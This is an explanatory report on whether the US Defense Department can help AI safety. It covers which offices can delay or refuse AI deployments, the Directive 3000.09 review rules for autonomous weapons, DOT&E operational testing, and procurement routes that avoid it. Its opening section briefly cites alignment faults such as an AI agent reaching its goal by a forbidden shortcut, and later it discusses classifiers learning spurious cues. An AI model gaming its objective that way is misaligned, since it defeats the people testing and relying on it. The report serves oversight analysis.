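# The Pentagon as a partner for AI safety: its testing tradition and its drive to adopt AI quickly

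## What safety advocates want from the Pentagon, and who holds which power there

The United States Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon after its headquarters, runs the American armed forces and buys their weapons. It has about three million military and civilian staff. Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025 gave the department the secondary title Department of War and gave its officials matching titles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The order did not change the department's legal name, so the same office may appear under different names in different documents.

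AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Its advocates have a practical reason to look at the Pentagon, which has long tested dangerous machinery. Since 1983, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, has provided for a director who oversees field trials of weapons. But since January 2026 the department has had orders from Secretary Pete Hegseth to field AI quickly and remove whatever slows it. Whether the Pentagon can help make AI safer depends on the office, because delay hurts some officials and not others, and because a few hold powers that Hegseth cannot take from them.

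The department's testers distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing happens during design, and the programme that builds the system runs or commissions it. Operational testing comes near the end, when typical users try a nearly finished system in realistic conditions and people outside the programme judge the result. Assurance is the whole body of evidence, from before and during use, that a system does what it should and doesn't do what it shouldn't. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers and users intend. Alignment researchers study faults such as an AI agent reaching its target by a forbidden shortcut. A missile that misses has a different kind of fault, because it has no goals that could go astray.

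### What advocates hope for and what they fear

Safety advocates most want a test that can stop a deployment. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. A major American weapon cannot go into full production until an official outside the programme has reported on its trials, and advocates would like something similar for AI. They would also like the Pentagon to pay for alignment research, as it has long paid for basic science, and to write safety standards into its contracts. A supplier that documents a model's failures for a military buyer may end up doing so for all its customers. Advocates also hope for incident reports, which have a modest precedent in the rule that the test director must ensure safety concerns from a major weapon's trials reach its programme manager in good time. Finally, they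 want a credible voice in government, because lawmakers find it harder to dismiss a warning about AI as speculation when it comes from a weapons tester.

Safety advocates worry that the Pentagon's talk of a race will lead rivals to cut their own safety work to keep up. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". Advocates also worry about secrecy, because a safety finding from inside a protected or classified programme might never reach the people who train civilian models. The strategy has a classified annex with further projects. In a companion memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Hegseth wants much of the work on technology unique to the military protected or classified, though he keeps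 basic research open.

The Pentagon is also pressing developers to drop their limits on how their AI is used. Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a service for any purpose the law permits, whatever the supplier's own policy. This demand led to the department's dispute with the laboratory Anthropic. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors of "tension with common commercial safety guardrails".

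Advocates who favour engagement can argue that the department will field AI with or without them, and that its testers would do better with expert help. Opponents can answer that outside experts lend respectability to a programme whose pace they cannot change. Much of this disagreement depends on whether any office that advocates can reach has the power to refuse or at least delay a deployment.

### Three questions to ask of any office

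Three questions help to settle that for either a rule or a programme. Who bears the consequences if the system fails? Who bears them if it is late? Does the power rest on a statute, a directive or a memorandum?

The incentives of a weapons programme manager show why the first two belong together. Under another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the money for a major weapon must also cover its required operational tests. A manager who asks for more trials therefore has less to spend on everything else and probably finishes later, and superiors notice both immediately. If the weapon fails in use, the harm falls on the troops who rely on it and the people near them, perhaps years later, when somebody else runs the programme. These incentives can reduce testing even when nobody is careless. Congress has addressed part of the problem by barring a contractor's employees from conducting the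 operational tests of their own company's major weapon, unless they would also help to run it in combat.

### Statute, directive, instruction, memorandum

The answer to the third question determines how long a refusal lasts. The Secretary cannot waive a statute by memorandum unless the statute allows it. The Secretary can change any rule below a statute, though some are harder to change than others. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which sets out how the department makes its own rules, distinguishes the kinds of document as follows (the row on statutes is added for comparison).

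| Document | Who approves it | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President | Creates offices, fixes reporting lines, sets duties | A later act, or an expiry date in the act |
| Directive | Usually the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Sets policy, assigns responsibilities, charters offices | Reissue or cancellation, due within ten years |
| Instruction | The head of a major staff office, such as an Under Secretary | Sets policy in that official's field; may add procedures | Reissue or cancellation, due within ten years |
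| Directive-type memorandum | The Secretary, the Deputy or the head of a staff office | Covers urgent matters until a regular document can replace it | After two years, unless extended |
| Secretarial policy memorandum | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Sets policy outside the regular process | No fixed term |

Once the drafting office has a text, the official timetable allows 160 working days for a new directive or instruction, or 192 with an optional early legal review. Other offices comment in that period and can formally object. Cancelling a directive takes 51 working days. A policy memorandum from the Secretary can skip this process, and the public cannot read it on the department's policy website. Hegseth issued his January orders on AI as memoranda, which he did release. A memorandum can also lead to changes in the slower documents. In the one on innovation offices, Hegseth told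 staff to revise all charters, directives, manuals and memoranda to match it.

Whether a requirement is in statute now matters in practice. In the AI strategy, Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". On that wording, the board could waive a requirement that appears only in a directive or instruction, such as Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It could not waive a requirement that Congress wrote into law.

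Statutory duties can lapse too. The test director's duty to send Congress an annual report would have expired on 31 January 2026, but Congress removed the expiry date in December 2021.

### Who can refuse what

Hegseth and his deputy, Stephen Feinberg, can stop almost any project in the department. They have made speed the measure of success. Feinberg receives monthly figures on how fast the leading AI projects deploy, and the Barrier Removal Board can pass obstacles up for immediate resolution. Delay hurts both men's standing with the President, whose policy of AI dominance the department's AI strategy quotes in its opening lines. A conspicuous failure would also hurt them, through hearings and bad press. But a successor can undo the orders they issue by memorandum by issuing new ones.

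Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, handles day-to-day AI policy. The January memorandum made him the department's only chief technology officer, with six organisations under him. They include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious early research, and the Test Resource Management Center, which manages test resources and develops test technology. Each of the six must pass a yearly review of its "demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". Michael can turn a project down, but he also oversees the board that waives requirements. Hegseth told an audience in Texas that Michael would report to him "every day" on whether the country is winning the technology competition, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026), so Michael would have to answer for any delay immediately. Congress created his post, but memoranda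 created the board and made him sole technology chief.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs department-wide AI programmes and houses the Responsible AI staff. Its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until 14 August 2025, when Feinberg moved the office under Michael by memorandum. The January reorganisation kept it there. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the office's predecessor, read the move as a message to the force that "This isn't a priority", while its supporters expected AI to get from laboratory to battlefield faster. The more awkward result for safety advocates is that the Responsible AI staff now work under the official whose job includes removing barriers.

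In May 2026 the office's chief, Cameron Stanley, reported its successes to a House subcommittee. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) counted 1.2 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, and more than 60,000 AI agents deployed through it. He cited contracts awarded in as little as 45 days and credited the office's systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, this year's campaign in the Middle East. He gave no figure for errors, incidents or systems that failed a test. Under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on measures of use and mission impact, so an office that withdrew a popular tool would do worse on those measures. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, asked how confident a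 user can be in the results and whether someone must test them separately before a commander relies on them. CDAO could do some of that testing, and it can set conditions for suppliers. But its authority rests on a charter directive, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg's memorandum gave Michael three months to recommend changes to that directive.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the services buy commercial technology, shows the difference a statute makes. It too once reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which senior officials reportedly said "impeded its influence". Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, and under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code the unit's director now reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority". When Hegseth put the unit under Michael's supervision in January, he had to add that the supervision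 was subject to the director's legal authorities. The unit gets credit for putting commercial products into use quickly, so its staff have little reason to refuse one. But its director could still take a safety concern to Hegseth without going through Michael, which is harder for Stanley because of Stanley's place in the hierarchy. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider a similar reporting line for CDAO.

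No office in the department has stronger legal protection for giving unwelcome opinions than the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. By law, the Director is independent of Michael and all acquisition officials, may go to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and has access to all records the Director considers necessary. The Director's annual report to Congress must have an unclassified version. Operational testing of major programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost, cannot begin until the Director approves the plan in writing. The department cannot make its final decision to move these programmes beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the congressional committees have received the Director's report. Delays do not hurt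 the Director, but passing a bad system would damage the reputation the office depends on.

These powers do not include a veto. The Director must state whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat, but an unfavourable report meets the legal condition as well as a favourable one does, and the Secretary may then proceed. The department may also put a system into operational use before the production decision, in which case the Director submits the report as soon as practicable.

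The Director's authority over AI is limited in two further ways. The legal definition of operational testing covers weapons, equipment and munitions for use in combat, and an office chatbot fits that definition badly. The Director can also only advise on developmental testing, the stage at which engineers shape a model's behaviour. However, the Director can designate any programme as a major programme, whatever it costs. It is unclear how far the office could use that power, since Congress requires "sufficient professional staff" without giving a number and Hegseth cut the staff in 2025.

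The services have their own operational test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. When a system is too small to count as major, the service's agency decides how many copies the testers need. The agency is also more likely than DOT&E to be the first independent body to examine a modest AI tool. Its commanders answer to the leaders of the service that wants the tool, so delay is more uncomfortable for them than for DOT&E. They can report that a system does not work, and the service must promptly send the results to DOT&E, but others decide whether to field the system.

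The House and Senate Armed Services Committees can turn a policy into a statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, which no Pentagon official can do. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both committees' versions of the act for fiscal 2026 directed the Secretary to develop AI governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee and assess models. Committee members hear from voters and employers when a programme slips, and from the press when one goes wrong. A prohibition they get into law stays in force when the Secretary changes, but it also needs the support of the rest of Congress and the President's signature, and the act usually used to pass one comes up only once a year.

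The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its auditors build their reputations by finding faults, whether a system is late or dangerous. They publish findings and recommendations, but they cannot block a system, and the department may decline to follow their advice. Lawmakers can order a review, and the Congressional Research Service lists as one option a GAO study of how the department manages AI and whether its reporting lines help or hinder fielding it safely. Advocates who want facts on the public record, and can persuade a committee to request a review, may achieve more this way than by lobbying an office that could block a system but has strong reasons not to.

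## Reading the approval rule for autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, before formal development begins and before the weapon goes into use. Ashton Carter issued the directive as Deputy Secretary in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved a rewrite in the same post in January 2023. Only the directive requires these approvals, so Hegseth can change them. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered him to update the directive within 90 days and called for a review every year. One purpose, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), is to make sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

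The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version had appeared in the public record by early December. Officials may need longer. The department's usual 160 working days for a new directive, counted from Trump's order, would end in January 2027. A 2023 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires Hegseth to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days. But he could have used an unpublished memorandum to change how officials apply the rule. Anyone who means to rely on a paragraph of the 2023 text should first ask the staff of the Under Secretary for Policy, where the directive originated, whether it still applies.

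### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The classification depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is, so even a very sophisticated weapon is not autonomous if it attacks only targets its operator chose.

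A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator decides which individual targets or "specific target groups" it will attack. Its software may still find and track targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the warhead. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but enemy tanks in general, or all tanks of one model, are not. Most "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous because the crew chooses the target and uses procedures that make it likely the missile's seeker will detect only that target when it switches on.

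Some autonomous weapons let an operator watch and step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive calls these weapons operator-supervised, but they are still autonomous because they can attack without waiting for the operator. People in the field often say that semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons have a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons have a human "out of the loop".

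The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or anything that is not a weapon system. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the department saw no need to add cyber weapons because other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

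For advocates concerned with general AI models, these exclusions matter more than the definitions. The rule does not cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy network. It most likely does not cover a language model that proposes targets to a planning staff either, because the model is not itself a weapon. The House version of the next defence act would address this second gap by making the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

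### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people misread this as requiring a person to approve each strike, or as a US ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive, and its senior reviews allow officials to approve autonomous weapons as well as refuse them. A supplier such as Anthropic, which refused to drop its own limit on fully autonomous weapons, could not rely on the directive to impose that limit.

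The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service says that human judgment here means being involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who sends a munition into an area may have exercised enough judgment if she knows what it will attack and who else is there, even though nobody approves the strike itself.

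The Pentagon's allies use different wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's defence ministry works to "appropriate human oversight" and describes its position as "meaningful human control". NATO refers to appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. "Control" seems to require more than "judgment", though under the British phrase the degree of human involvement also depends on context.

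Because "appropriate" is a vague standard, a programme office can defend almost any design as appropriate for its mission, and a reviewer can refuse one as inappropriate without proving that it breaks a precise rule. The directive is more exact about the equipment and training that support human judgment. Operators must be able to see which actions they have to take and which the system will take. They must get clear feedback on its status and know how to switch its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators are trained to use it.

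In April 2026, the military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how commanders choose and strike targets. Bloomberg reported that the new doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor it. For weapons, this resembles the operator-supervised category that Directive 3000.09 already allows. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also write doctrine on autonomous weapons in accordance with the directive, so the new doctrine does not by itself cancel a review. It may have more effect on targeting software that is not a weapon, where human monitoring could become normal practice without any approval under the directive.

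### The tests a weapon must pass

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the department buys them and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme. Engineers must verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. The system must then go through realistic developmental and operational tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It has to finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

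Two of the requirements are close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system's autonomy on new data to correct faults found in the field. After initial operational testing, any change to the system requires further tests to show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, DOT&E can direct extra tests of how the system behaves in that state.

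The directive doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. Its tests must produce "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is "sufficiently robust", and its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Allowing some risk is reasonable, since the only way to eliminate it is never to fire the weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and CDAO is supposed to issue guidance on testing the AI inside these weapons. An outside researcher who proposes a measurable threshold, or a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour, can cite a specific paragraph of the directive to either office.

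### Two reviews and one waiver

Autonomous weapons need senior approval in addition to the ordinary tests, unless an exemption applies. The table lists the officials who must sign and the main points they must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
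| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the system, its doctrine and its training allow it |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security features are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under such conditions and shown that reprogramming is quick enough |
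| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

For a major programme, formal development starts at the milestone where the department commits to engineering the system. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes therefore come before approval is required. Fielding means operational use, even of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

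All three officials must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. Michael is under pressure to move fast. The Vice Chairman represents forces that may want the weapon soon but would suffer if it hit their own side. The Under Secretary for Policy receives the requests and appoints the chair of the working group that supports the reviews. That office does not build or buy weapons, so it probably loses the least from a delay. DOT&E and CDAO sit on the working group, but only in an advisory role. The group's members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so an outside expert can influence a review only through one of them.

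The directive makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. That assignment will need attention if Autonomous Warfare Command starts developing its own weapons. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" and to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

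Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people, to defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
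- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing rules. The department's buying rules must also require programmes to record why they are exempt, before development and again before fielding, so auditors should have a record to request.

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews at the request of the Vice Chairman or any of the three Under Secretaries. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers. The duties on testing and human judgment would remain in force under a waiver, but senior officials would no longer have to confirm that they had been met. Delays already count against the current Deputy Secretary, Feinberg.

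The Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive the reviews too, but Hegseth's January strategy did not settle whether the board would have to follow the directive's waiver procedure. The answer affects oversight because Congress has required notice only of waivers issued under the directive.

### One munition taken through the rule

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. After launch, this one would search a few square kilometres for half an hour and dive on any vehicle its software recognises as a mobile missile launcher.

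The directive applies, since this is a guided weapon with a warhead. The crew has chosen an area and a type of target, but the software will choose the vehicle, so the munition is autonomous. If the crew had watched three particular launchers drive into a wood and sent the munition after those three, it would have been working semi-autonomously. The Army would still need a review, because a weapon with both modes requires one. No exemption applies, because the munition attacks rather than defends and its force is lethal.

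Before formal development, the Army sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The reviewers check that the design keeps the munition within its assigned area and half-hour limit. If it finds no target in that time or drifts off course, it must abort or consult its operator, though under heavy jamming it may only be able to abort. The reviewers ask how it will respond to a fuel lorry shaped like a launcher. They also examine the test plan and a preliminary legal review. Michael is one of the three officials who must approve the request.

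Testers then try the munition against decoys, jamming and false navigation signals. They should also check whether the classifier has learned to recognise the tyre tracks around launchers instead of the launchers. Such a fault might appear only on unfamiliar terrain. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes Michael's place, and the reviewers want results instead of the plans they accepted earlier. If they refuse, the directive's flow chart ends in an instruction not to field the system. If they agree, commanders must use the munition in line with its testing and approval, so an approval based on trials in open desert should not carry over to a city.

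The same airframe could also be used for defense, circling above a base full of soldiers and ramming incoming drones during a massed attack while an operator watches and can call it off. It would still pick its own targets, but it would fall within the second exemption in the list above, so no Under Secretary would have to review it. The reviews would be required again if the munition also attacked the people launching the drones, or if nobody could call it off.

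The remaining checks on this version are getting faster too. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Hegseth's order of 28 September on defences against drones. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The case for speed is strong, since a base under drone attack cannot wait. But rejecting a request now takes more paperwork than approving one, and a hurried test could fail to reveal that a munition can mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one.

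A software update to the original munition is harder to classify. The Army needs a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so much that the updated munition falls outside the original approval. Adding air-defence radars to the target list would probably require a review, but better recognition of the same launchers on the same terrain probably would not. An update that let a previously pilot-steered munition pick its own targets would require one unless the munition's new role were exempt.

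Nobody has put a number on "substantially", and the service that wants the update makes the first judgment. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when asked. If engineers retrain the software every few weeks, a series of small updates could together produce a weapon the reviewers never approved. The rule guards against this by comparing the updated weapon with the approved version, not with last month's. But someone in the Army has to keep making that comparison, and reporting a substantial change would slow the Army's own programme.

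### What Congress and the public can see

The Congressional Research Service lists three duties to report to Congress, each from a different defence authorisation act. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the 30-day notice of changes to the directive, which must include reasons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a comprehensive annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and this duty lasts until the end of 2029. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act added the notice of waivers and wrote it into the U.S. Code, so Hegseth cannot end it by rewriting the directive.

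The public learns much less. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the same research service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, when asked, would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon, or whether programmes have mostly designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. The annual report under section 1066 is the most likely place to find out, and an advocate with access to a committee member could ask how many weapons officials have approved, refused and exempted.

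### Whether to tighten or loosen the rule

Officials who want a looser rule can point to battlefield conditions. When jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, a munition that must wait for permission is useless. In a second white paper from 2018, the government argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. Drones also change quickly, and reviewing each substantial change could leave troops with outdated software. These are good reasons to build such weapons and to keep reviews short, but weaker reasons to drop the reviews, because a claim of greater accuracy needs testing before anyone can rely on it.

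Changing a few words in a definition could loosen the rule more than removing an entire review. If a type of vehicle counted as a "specific target group", the Army's loitering munition would become semi-autonomous and need no senior approval. It therefore makes sense to read the glossary of any new version first.

Some experts would keep the structure. When the 2023 text appeared, several told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits and mainly turned a vague process into a procedure that programmes could follow. For the pending update, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* similarly favours tighter definitions without a wholesale rewrite, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably and the present categories may not suit platforms that use AI in new ways.

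Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version of the rule an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants at least to keep the existing rule. A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits human judgment. He wrote that weaker safeguards and reviews would risk "friendly fire and civilian harm" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The department cannot easily dismiss this argument as hostility to the military, because American troops would be among the victims.

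The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June, in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. The draft would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, fail-safes would have to allow manual control, and the system would have to keep records of its target selection. The draft would also create a central store of data on failures and near misses, which safety advocates have long wanted, and forbid the use of these technologies in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's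 budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's version would have the Pentagon update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it has fewer specifics and leaves more to the department. If the Senate text became law, neither Hegseth nor the Barrier Removal Board could set the reviews aside unless the act allowed it. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November. The Senate draft largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. After the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so he could try again next year if the reviews are dropped from this year's act.

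## Judging whether testing can stop an AI system

The senators who want to make DOT&E accountable for autonomous weapons would be relying on a procedure that the office has applied to large weapons for four decades. The procedure can delay a weapon and embarrass its supporters. But Congress designed it for equipment manufactured in batches, and much of the AI that the Pentagon buys does not have to go through it.

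### From test plan to production decision

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code establishes the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Section 4171 requires major weapons to undergo an operational test before full production.

The process starts with the plan, including its budget, which the Director must approve. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 detailed plans and rejected one of each, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Neither of the rejected documents provided enough resources to check the computer models that the testers meant to use. More often the office approves a plan with conditions, such as requiring testers to try every intended capability.

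Troops then use the system in the field, a trial that computer modelling or a review of design documents cannot replace. A company that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data and judging performance. If that rule applied to a language model, the laboratory that trained the model could not help choose the benchmark the model had to pass.

The Director's staff analyse the results and judge whether the system is effective and suitable. A system is effective if a unit can complete its mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable and safe enough for the unit to keep using. The Director then sends a report to the Secretary, two Under Secretaries and the congressional defence committees. Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary, who can add comments but cannot soften the findings. Full production cannot begin until the Director has reported, but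 it can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable, so the Director's influence depends on how the Secretary and Congress respond to the findings.

Officials do sometimes act on test results. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests, as members of both armed services committees recall in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The test results gave Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger grounds to cancel the Sergeant York in 1985, but the decision was his.

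The Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, a portable device that warns troops of chemical weapons, is a more recent case and closer to the problems of AI. It is too small to count as a major programme, but DOT&E chose to oversee it from 2018. The services completed a joint operational test in August 2024, which exposed serious faults. Afterwards the programme office had the supplier change the detection software to find more agents and raise fewer false alarms, and added a heat sink to reduce overheating. Soldiers who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one. DOT&E took the detector off its oversight list in July 2025, before the soldier trial meant to check the repairs. It said that development had stabilised, but wrote in its annual report that an accurate evaluation was not yet possible. An AI supplier that corrects a model after a failed test could likewise leave its buyers without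 confirmation that the fixes work.

### Which AI purchases avoid the procedure

The legal duty to test falls mainly on major programmes. DOT&E can also oversee others, and its criteria include weapons that enable a critical mission and programmes with a high level of interest from Congress or the department. A persistent member of a congressional committee could therefore help to get an AI system onto DOT&E's oversight list. If DOT&E doesn't add the system, whether it must undergo independent operational testing depends largely on how the department buys it.

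| Route | Typical use | Position on independent operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Major programme | Expensive weapons | The law requires an approved plan, a field trial and a report to Congress |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototyping and rapid fielding | The test law does not name this route, so DOT&E must choose to oversee a project |
| Software pathway | Software that developers update continually | There is no production stage for the law to hold up |
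| Other transaction agreement | Prototypes, under a contract outside ordinary procurement rules | The form of contract is no exemption, but a small project may never trigger the duty |
| Commercial service | Finished products, such as a chatbot subscription | The service is rarely a weapon or a major programme |

The middle tier has the best-documented gap in oversight. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these projects, yet by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO auditors that the services could use the middle tier to avoid testing. GAO reported this as a concern but did not claim to have found any cases. It asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E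 should have an explicit duty to oversee such projects.

The law also fits software badly because Section 4171 withholds permission to move beyond small early batches, but copying a model costs almost nothing and one copy on a server can reach the whole force. A new department instruction may send more AI down the software pathway. According to ExecutiveGov, it took effect on 8 September 2026 and directs programmes to use that pathway by default, with other transactions and commercial solutions openings, a quick way of soliciting commercial technology. Teams must still plan operational evaluation early and connect it to the automated systems that build and release their software. But *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that each component, such as a military service or defence agency, decides what risks matter for each AI capability and whether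 it performs well enough to deploy, so the organisation that wants the tool also judges it.

Many of these purchases do not need a mock battle. A chatbot that drafts leave requests can go into use after a simpler check, and troops facing new drones have good reason to want a prototype soon. The difficulty comes when a tool's use changes. Staff may use a commercial model to summarise reports and later to rank targets, and nothing in the original purchase would force a new operational test.

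### What the May 2025 cuts changed

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any function that was redundant or not required by law. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found such functions and that they slowed the delivery of good systems. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support and promised to save more than $300 million a year. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the change returned DOT&E to its "statutory intent as an oversight body" and gave the services greater trust, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*.

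The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorised civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber team had nine of its original ten posts again, but the land and expeditionary warfare team had five of its original 19. DOT&E also closed its emerging technologies directorate, a loss for anyone who hoped the office would develop methods for AI.

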